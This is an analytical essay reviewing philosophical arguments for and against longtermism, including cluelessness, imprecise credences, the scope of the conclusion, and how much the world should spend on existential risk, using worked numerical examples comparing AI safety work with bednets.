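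Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of *unknown* odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents would justify that preference for both colours. A donor with this attitude might choose bednets over AI safety work, because the odds that bednets save lives are fairly well known and the odds that AI safety work does are not.

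Greaves and MacAskill answer that ambiguity aversion is irrational, which some philosophers dispute, and that it wouldn't favour bednets anyway. An altruist should care about ambiguity in the state of the world, not in their own contribution. For example, someone who already stands to win $100 if the unknown urn produces a red ball can remove all the ambiguity by taking a similar bet on black from the same urn, because they are then certain to win one of the two. This is true even though the second bet, taken alone, is more ambiguous than one on the known urn. The risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more ambiguous.

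### Effects and considerations nobody foresees

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who as a boy rescued another boy from drowning in the Danube. By Kühberger's account, the other boy was Adolf Hitler. Every act has consequences for centuries, if only because it changes which children are born, and nobody can predict most of those consequences.

Someone who pulls a child out of a river has no reason to think the rescue is more likely to lead to a future tyrant than a future benefactor, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill call this simple cluelessness and consider it harmless. AI safety research is different because it has an intended long-term effect. They think it would be too pessimistic to say that such work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm.

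They take the possibility of missing something important more seriously. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering that science could transform the world. People today are probably overlooking things of similar importance. Greaves and MacAskill call this conscious unawareness and make three points in reply:

- Missing a consideration is like missing a fact, and a decision can be rational without all the facts.
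- One can add a catch-all possibility to the calculation, for everything one hasn't thought of.
- The argument needs only one good enough option, so overlooking better ones doesn't matter.

It is hard to give the catch-all a value. Suppose the known effects of $1 billion of AI work lower the risk by one in 100,000, while the unknown effects could raise or lower it by two in 100,000. If the two directions are equally likely, the expected reduction is still one in 100,000. But there is little evidence for the judgement that they are equally likely. The forum post *Brief notes on key limitations* argues that even Mogensen understates our uncertainty, because he leaves out crucial considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

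### Are the numbers arbitrary?

With so little evidence, the calculation may only reflect the opinions of the people who make it. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection, but they think that any credences (degrees of belief) on which the argument fails are unreasonable. As an example of such credences, they combine 10¹⁴ future lives with a 0.001% risk of an AI catastrophe, and suppose that $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10,000 lives for $1 billion, or 0.001 lives per $100, which is a twenty-fifth of what bednets achieve.

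The table varies the two judgements and keeps 10¹⁴ lives at stake. It shows lives saved per $100.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | $1 billion removes 1% of it | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Only the last figure is below the 0.025 lives that bednets save, but 0.1 is only four times that number, which falls short of "many times". Both inputs behind the last figure have precedents. Fodor's estimate of the risk is half of 0.001%, and in Jones's baseline the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk. Only the two together produce such a low result, and Jones himself starts from a risk of 1%. Greaves and MacAskill are right that this combination is extreme, but "unreasonable" is too strong because each input has a serious defender.

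### When the evidence doesn't support one number

Alternatively, perhaps nobody should have a precise credence here. Mogensen represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence. He combines this with the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set.

Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish, while the Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for about $4,500. But saving lives may raise or lower the future population, and it is unclear whether a larger population would be better. These indirect effects could be good or bad, and they could outweigh the direct ones. He concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity.

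The same reasoning, applied to AI safety, can remove the verdict altogether. Take the earlier case in which $1 billion of AI work changes a 0.1% risk by a hundredth of its size, downwards if it succeeds and upwards if it backfires. Someone whose credence in backfiring spans 30% to 55% gets between +40 and −10 lives saved per $100. The figure for bednets falls within that range, so the maximality rule permits either option. Someone who takes the midpoint, 42.5%, gets 15 lives per $100, 600 times as many as bednets save. Only the second person has a reason to be a longtermist, even though the two have nearly the same view of the evidence.

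Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable set of probability functions contains one on which AI work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they admit this is less clear than their claim about precise credences. But on the function in their example, the work still does a little good, and a function on which it does net harm is a greater threat to their argument. It may be too pessimistic to insist that harm is as likely as success, but a person with imprecise credences only declines to rule that out.

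The dispute therefore depends on whether beliefs should be this imprecise. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues against always settling on a precise estimate, and warns that if our beliefs should be indeterminate, we may be clueless about how our decisions affect the long term. A defender of precision can reply that a single probability distribution can express a great deal of doubt by spreading its weight over many possible values. But the choice of distribution is still partly arbitrary, and in the example above a small change in it determines whether the work is expected to do good or harm.

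Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to the view that someone with no evidence should have a credence covering the whole range from 0 to 1. In some cases, the range would stay just as wide whatever the person observed, so they could never learn from experience. This objection rules out total suspension of judgement but not a range as narrow as 30% to 55%.

The maximality rule is also flawed, because it can permit an option that is never the best. Suppose options X, Y and Z are worth 100, 0 and 40 on one function and 0, 100 and 40 on another. The rule permits Z because neither X nor Y beats it on both functions. Mogensen mentions a stricter rule that would exclude Z, but the two rules permit the same choices when there are only two options, such as bednets and AI safety.

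A longtermist who accepts imprecise credences therefore needs to find work that does good on every reasonable view of its effects. Searching for large asteroids comes closer to meeting this standard than AI research does, because a telescope survey is less likely to backfire. But if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, finding the remaining 10 km asteroids would do only about a thousandth as much good per dollar as bednets do in the near term.

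## How far does the conclusion reach?

Greaves and Tarsney argue that even if the premises are true and the arithmetic works, much less follows than many longtermists believe. The standard argument most directly supports minimal longtermism, the thesis that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to addressing technological existential risks for the sake of the far future. Many people who accept the argument also hold expansive longtermism, which goes further in three respects.

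| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Perhaps only direct work on technological existential risks | Many, with little in common |
| Decisions | Unrestricted giving, career choice, regulation in a few areas | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Resources | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Remains true even after more than 50% of world GDP goes to the far future |

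Someone can be expansive about one row and minimal about another. Greaves and Tarsney think that expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are far more speculative than those for minimal longtermism. They mostly leave the question open and say they often lean in different directions.

### Other ways to improve the far future

Some work reduces existential risk indirectly. Better education might produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics, better forecasting might give earlier warning of dangerous technology, and preventing war between great powers would lower the risk from nuclear weapons. Most of this work also benefits people now, so governments already spend heavily on it, and an extra dollar may do less good there than if spent on bednets. Greaves and Tarsney make exceptions for long-term forecasting, which few people fund, and for health systems in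 poor countries. On the figures used earlier, the exception for health systems holds only if far more than 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake.

Patient philanthropy and space settlement fare best in their review among the options that don't aim mainly at reducing risk. A patient philanthropist invests money for decades or centuries so that later altruists have more to spend. Most donors want results soon, so the world probably saves too little for this purpose.

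Whether waiting helps depends on several rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund earns 3% a year after inflation and has a 1% chance each year of being lost to seizure or bad management, while the cost of saving a life rises by 1.5% a year as the world gets richer. After 200 years, $100 would have grown to about $37,000, but the fund would have only a 13% chance of still existing, and each life would cost 20 times as much to save. In expectation, the money would save 2.5 times as many lives as it would now, rising to ten times as many after 500 years. With a return of 2.5%, waiting would save slightly fewer lives than spending now. So Greaves and Tarsney are probably right that some extra saving would be an improvement, but a benefit many times that of bednets requires good returns for a very long time. The fund's best use might also be reducing later existential risks.

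The case for settling space sooner is that the universe is expanding, so the number of galaxies people could ever reach falls every year, and an earlier start raises the limit on how large civilisation can become. Donors could pay for research on propulsion, or for legal work that makes settlement attractive to every country. Bostrom thought ensuring that settlement happens at all was more important than hurrying it. Much of this work could count as risk reduction too, because the definitions of existential catastrophe common in the field are broad enough to include humanity never leaving the Earth.

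Faster economic growth looks like a weaker way to improve the far future. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that it would leave people better off at every later time. Greaves and Tarsney reply that extra wealth eventually adds little to welfare and that the Earth can support only so many people, so faster growth mostly gets humanity to the same limits sooner.

### Four ways to change a trajectory

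Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a way to calculate what reaching the ceiling sooner is worth. He draws a curve, v(t), for the value of humanity per year at time t. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end. He then defines four simple changes:

- An advancement moves the curve earlier, so that humanity reaches every later stage a year sooner, for example.
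- A speed-up compresses the curve, so that every later stretch of progress takes, say, 1% less time.
- A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount at every time.
- An enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage at every time.

If humanity's end has a fixed date, as it would if the Sun caused it, an advancement of length d skips a period of length d at today's value, v₀, and adds a period of the same length at the final value, v₁. It is therefore worth about (v₁ − v₀) × d. If humanity's own technology causes the end, faster progress may bring the end forward too. The future then loses a period at today's value and gains nothing, so the advancement is worth −v₀ × d. The value doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts in either case.

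The table applies Ord's formulas to an invented future. Humanity's value is 1 unit a year now, rises steadily to 5 units a year over the next 1,000 years, and stays there until humanity ends after a million years.

| Change | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 4 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1% | 20 | −49,500 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 10,000 | – |
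| Enhancement of 1% | 50,000 | – |
| Chance of surviving present dangers raised by 1% (say, from 80% to 80.8%) | 50,000 | – |

Ord thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive. If that costs $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, and produces value equal to four years of the present world, it saves the equivalent of about 900 million lives at $110,000 each. That is about 28 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. For an advancement to do ten times as much good per dollar as bednets, humanity's final value per year would have to be over 1,100 times today's, which is possible if people settle space but very hard to imagine on one planet.

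Gains and enhancements look much better in the table, but a change counts as one only if it would never have happened otherwise. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. Most other discoveries and reforms would probably have come later anyway too. Preventing extinction doesn't have this problem, because nobody can reverse extinction later.

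This is also the main problem with trying to improve humanity's values and institutions. Greaves and Tarsney add that people have attempted such improvements for thousands of years, in competing directions, and that any estimate of the benefits is highly subjective. They acknowledge that a low estimate is subjective too. They suggest starting from a confident assumption that any given choice barely affects the long-term future, and moving only a little from it when the evidence is weak.

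### Better futures

William MacAskill is more optimistic. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is "in the same ballpark of priority" as making survival more likely. The supplement by MacAskill and Trammell (2025), *The basic case for better futures*, models the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss.

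MacAskill expects that, even if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. Suppose the chance of survival, S, is 80%, and the value of the future if we survive, F, is 10% of the best achievable. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best achievable. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, while making F perfect would raise it to 80%. Adding one percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one to S, so work on F would do as much good per dollar even if it added only an eighth as many percentage points.

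The model shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether anyone can achieve it. MacAskill accepts that this work is probably less tractable. Any improvement also has to last, most plausibly because the people who build powerful AI systems fix the values that will guide civilisation afterwards. Heather Browning and Walter Veit make a related argument about animals, which they summarise in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). People kill more animals each year than humans have ever lived, and Browning and Veit think it urgent to include animals' interests before values become locked in, for example through the design of AI systems. If they and MacAskill are right, longtermists have more to do than prevent catastrophes, but much of the extra work will still concern AI.

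### Which decisions does the argument cover?

The standard argument is about people who are free to choose between causes. A transport minister isn't, because the rest of the government or the courts would stop any attempt to spend the transport budget on AI safety. Other decisions, such as what to have for breakfast, don't include options like negotiating an arms treaty. Greaves and MacAskill think it possible, but far from obvious, that far-future effects also matter most in a much wider class of decisions, such as whether to have a child.

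One way to extend the argument to more decisions is through their effect on donations. If a woman gives half of the money she has left each month to an organisation that works to prevent engineered pandemics, everything she buys affects how much she donates. But most people give nothing to such work, and many choices, such as where to sit at dinner, have practically no financial effects.

The "many levers" argument, which Greaves and Tarsney credit to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is more general. Economic growth, population, education, social norms and the relative power of states probably all affect the far future, and nearly every choice affects at least one of them. An expensive breakfast, for example, leaves less money to save, and a nutritious one may make someone more productive at work. Because the future is so large, even a tiny effect on it might matter more than how good the breakfast tastes.

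The answer depends on how much better risk reduction is than bednets. Suppose that someone saves a dollar on breakfast and that one part in 100,000 of it eventually goes to reducing existential risk, about the share of world GDP that Greaves and Tarsney assume is spent on it now. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, with 10¹⁴ lives at stake, each dollar of AI work saves one life. The cheaper breakfast then saves 0.00001 lives, or over two and a half hours of healthy life at 30 years per life, which is worth more than a nicer breakfast. If risk reduction is only ten times as good as bednets, the benefit is 24 seconds of healthy life.

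Even this calculation is too generous, because the café owner now has the dollar spent on breakfast and may be just as likely to pass some of it on. A breakfast's long-run effects almost certainly don't cancel out exactly, but they could still be small, and a person who wants to act on them also has to know whether they are good or bad. Greaves and Tarsney call the many levers argument suggestive but inconclusive. It seems weaker than that for ordinary choices, since nobody has estimated the size or direction of their effects.

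### Thorstad on scope

Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, gives three reasons to think that far-future benefits rarely swamp near-future ones.

The first is rapid diminution, which means the probability of a large long-term effect often falls faster than the size of the effect grows. Suppose the long-term effect of an action follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is less than one in a million, and much larger effects add almost nothing to the average. Thorstad supports this with research on how long historical shocks last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the wars, the most heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam did not differ significantly from other areas in population, poverty or consumption. Researchers have found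 a few effects that may have lasted for centuries, such as lower trust in regions that suffered most from the African slave trade, but these findings are often disputed.

His second reason is that possible benefits and harms often cancel each other out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. Few studies check forecasts made even 20 to 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed. Thorstad knows of none outside narrow scientific fields that check forecasts made centuries ahead.

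Third, people can choose only among options they are aware of. Perhaps treating 17 particular children for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the course of history. But a donor with $5,000 can't identify those children, and in practice has to choose among a few charities.

These are good reasons to reject the many levers argument as a guide to everyday life. They don't disprove it, because evidence about the decades after a war can't rule out a very small chance of a much longer effect. They also do little to weaken the standard argument, since a philanthropist needs only one good enough option and already knows of several.

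Thorstad accepts that longtermism was probably true of one decision, the US Congress's choice to fund the Spaceguard Survey. Extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress knew what it could buy. But his cost estimate contains a mistake. He assumes 10¹³ future lives, one impact by an asteroid over 1 km across every 6,000 centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction. His estimate of about $7 per future life leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact in a given century. Including it raises the cost to $42,000, about ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. With his other figures unchanged, Spaceguard is ten times as cost-effective as bednets only if there are at least 10¹⁵ future lives, even assuming that a warning would always prevent extinction.

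AI safety work fully shares only one of the advantages Thorstad finds in Spaceguard, the permanence of extinction. Forecasters have no long record of predicting AI's effects, and the safety work might backfire. If washing out is as common as Thorstad thinks, it also threatens minimal longtermism, because the cautious version of the argument relies on AI.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard argument may also be more robust when applied to institutions, such as governments, than to individuals. One reason to agree is that a government can spend enough to lower the probability of existential catastrophe by one in 100,000, while a donor giving $10,000 can lower it by only one in ten billion.

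### How much should the world spend?

The standard argument compares the next dollar spent on risk reduction with the next dollar spent on bednets. It doesn't show how quickly the advantage would shrink as spending grew. Greaves and Tarsney explore this by assuming logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of spending produces the same benefit. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed this as a law for scientific knowledge, and Cotton-Barratt argued that it roughly holds for problems of unknown difficulty, as long as spending is neither very small nor very large.

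Suppose the world can spend money only on consumption and on reducing existential risk. Let c and m be the shares of world GDP spent on each, with values A × ln(c) and B × ln(m). An extra dollar is then worth A/c in consumption and B/m in risk reduction, in the same units. m is now 0.001% of GDP, or about $1 billion a year. The benchmark is an extra dollar for someone living on $500 a year. If everyone lived on $500, consumption would be 4% of world GDP, so the benchmark is worth A/0.04.

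If risk reduction is now k times as good as the benchmark, then

B/0.00001 = k × A/0.04, so B/A = k/4,000.

The best division makes the last dollar equally valuable in both uses, which means that m/c = B/A. Since m + c = 1, the best share for risk reduction is

m = k/(4,000 + k).

The last column of the table is based on a harsher assumption, that each doubling of spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter instead of a half.

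| Present advantage (k) | Best share of GDP, logarithmic returns | Best share, faster-falling returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.016% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.16% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 0.5% |

Greaves and Tarsney work out the cases of 10 and 10,000, and report that longtermists disagree about which is closer to the truth. The Earth-only estimate for AI, 4,000 times as much good as bednets, would imply spending half of everything the world produces. The share would be higher if bednets do more good than cash for the poor.

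The high figures depend on returns staying logarithmic up to very high levels of spending. Going from $1 billion to 71% of GDP takes 16 doublings, and nobody has evidence about spending on that scale. If the first doubling removed 1% of the risk, all 16 would remove only about 16%. If returns fall faster, even a 10,000-fold advantage justifies spending only 0.5% of GDP. The low figures are more robust. Even 0.016% of GDP is $16 billion a year, more than eight times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

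Greaves and Tarsney also ask what a very large commitment would be like for people alive now. In their bleak scenario, most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, a few grow just enough rice and beans to feed the rest, and healthcare and the arts wither. In the other scenario, good specialised projects soon run out, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity, which people want anyway. Greaves and Tarsney find the bleak scenario somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. That is a good reason not to attempt it, but it doesn't settle whether the bleak world would be better if people could bear it.

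### From better to ought

The conclusion so far is about which options are better, and it doesn't yet follow that anyone ought to choose them. Many people believe in side-constraints, which forbid acts such as torture even when the results would be good, and in prerogatives, which allow people to give extra weight to their own lives and families.

Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with the stakes-sensitivity argument:

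1. People ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, provided that this breaks no serious side-constraint and overrides only minor prerogatives.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose a near-best option.

If the near-best options are also near-best for the far future, and do most of their good there, people ought to choose such options, a view called deontic strong longtermism.

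Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise by pointing out that most people would tell a lie to save a friend's life, and that in wartime people may lose their usual freedom to enjoy luxuries or avoid danger. The second premise is most plausible when someone has already decided how much to give and is only choosing where to send it, since giving to AI safety instead of bednets breaks no promise and costs the donor nothing extra. The premise is less clear when someone is deciding how much to give.

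The argument doesn't permit atrocities, because the first premise applies only where there are no serious side-constraints. Greaves and MacAskill add that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. These points are a reasonable answer to Häggström's worry about a president who attacks a whole country to stop one dangerous person, provided leaders respect the side-constraints when they believe humanity's survival is at stake.

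In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen criticises an earlier version of the argument with a well-known example. A man trapped in a television transmitter room is getting painful shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match. Many philosophers think we ought to free him however many people are watching. Yet if each viewer's small enjoyment adds to the total, it would be better to leave him there when enough people are watching. In that case, what we ought to do differs from what is best, however high the stakes are.

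The example also counts against the newer first premise, because stopping the broadcast violates no serious constraint and requires little sacrifice from the rescuer. But a longtermist can limit the premise to cases where the benefits to each person are of similar size. A future person who never lives, or who lives under a permanent tyranny, loses far more than a viewer who misses an hour of football.

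Some philosophers would object that each future person gets only a tiny chance of a benefit. Greaves and MacAskill reply that voters and soldiers also have only a tiny chance of helping any particular person, and may still have a duty to act. They concede that voters and soldiers don't give up an opportunity to save many identified lives, but neither does a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets. In GiveWell's example from Guinea, nets lower each person's risk of death by roughly 1 in 1,100, and nobody knows whose life they will save. The corresponding figure for $1 billion of AI work is 1 in 100,000. Mogensen himself rejects the view that one identified life outweighs any number of statistical ones, because it would mean treating a single patient instead of vaccinating billions.

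**People who would not otherwise exist.** Mogensen considers the non-identity problem a more serious obstacle. In his example, Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare, so it would be better to wait, but this leaves open whether she is obliged to.

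Mogensen considers a woman who can have either a blind child or a sighted one. She could permissibly have the blind child if the only alternative were having no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were having the sighted one. It would be surprising if she were forbidden to have the blind child instead of the sighted one, and Mogensen finds no good explanation of why she would be. If she may make the worse choice once, she may presumably make it any number of times, so she would have no duty to avoid the total loss, however large it became. Preventing a permanent dictatorship might likewise be much better for the future without being obligatory.

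Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would also count against climate policy. Most of the damage from climate change will affect people not yet born, and any serious climate policy changes which people are born, but governments clearly ought to act. This reply is persuasive, though a critic could base part of that duty on the interests of people already alive. It is harder to apply to extinction, because then no future people would exist at all, and few people think that anyone has a duty to have happy children.

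The forum post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* answers another critic, Charlotte Unruh, whose chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* rejects a duty to make the future go best. The post calls the first premise extremely modest, since even someone who thinks torture is always wrong can accept it. It adds that good people want to act well, not only to do their duty. If so, Mogensen's argument matters less in practice, because he agrees that the better future gives Hiroko a moral reason to wait. But a government that taxes people to pay for risk reduction probably needs a stronger justification than that.

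**Demandingness.** If the best level of spending were 71% of world GDP, an obligation to spend that much would be extremely demanding. Greaves and Tarsney say that someone who finds this unacceptable should reject the idea that we must always do what is best, and needn't change their view of what *is* best. They compare the case to global poverty, where few people think they must give away 99% of their income, but many think they should give something. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. Spending 0.25% of world GDP would cost an average of about $31 per person a year, so the objection has little force against minimal longtermism.

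### Longtermism or existential risk?

If reducing technological existential risk is the only good way to improve the far future, "longtermism" may be a misleading name for the conclusion. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it would then be equally true, and more informative, to say that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on those risks. The broader name may also make projects with little chance of working seem more credible. Someone who hears that longtermism is well supported might fund a campaign to improve human values for the next million years, although the evidence for such a campaign is far weaker than the evidence for work on pandemics.

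For practical purposes, "existential risk" is a better label than "longtermism". A philanthropist or minister can see from it what to work on, and doesn't have to care about people a million years from now to act on it, since the interests of people alive today already justify a good deal of prevention. It also suits a movement that wants to redirect part of some budgets rather than transform everyone's morality.

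However, the name "existential risk" leaves out the reason for wanting to reduce it. People who care only about the present and people who care about the far future can support the same pandemic programme but disagree about a refuge that would save very few people now, or about how long to delay a risky technology. The name also doesn't cover patient philanthropy, or most of what MacAskill means by better futures, unless we stretch it to include every future that falls far short of what was possible. Under that definition, a peaceful civilisation that lasted hundreds of millions of years but never left Earth would count as a catastrophe, which would probably confuse people outside the field.
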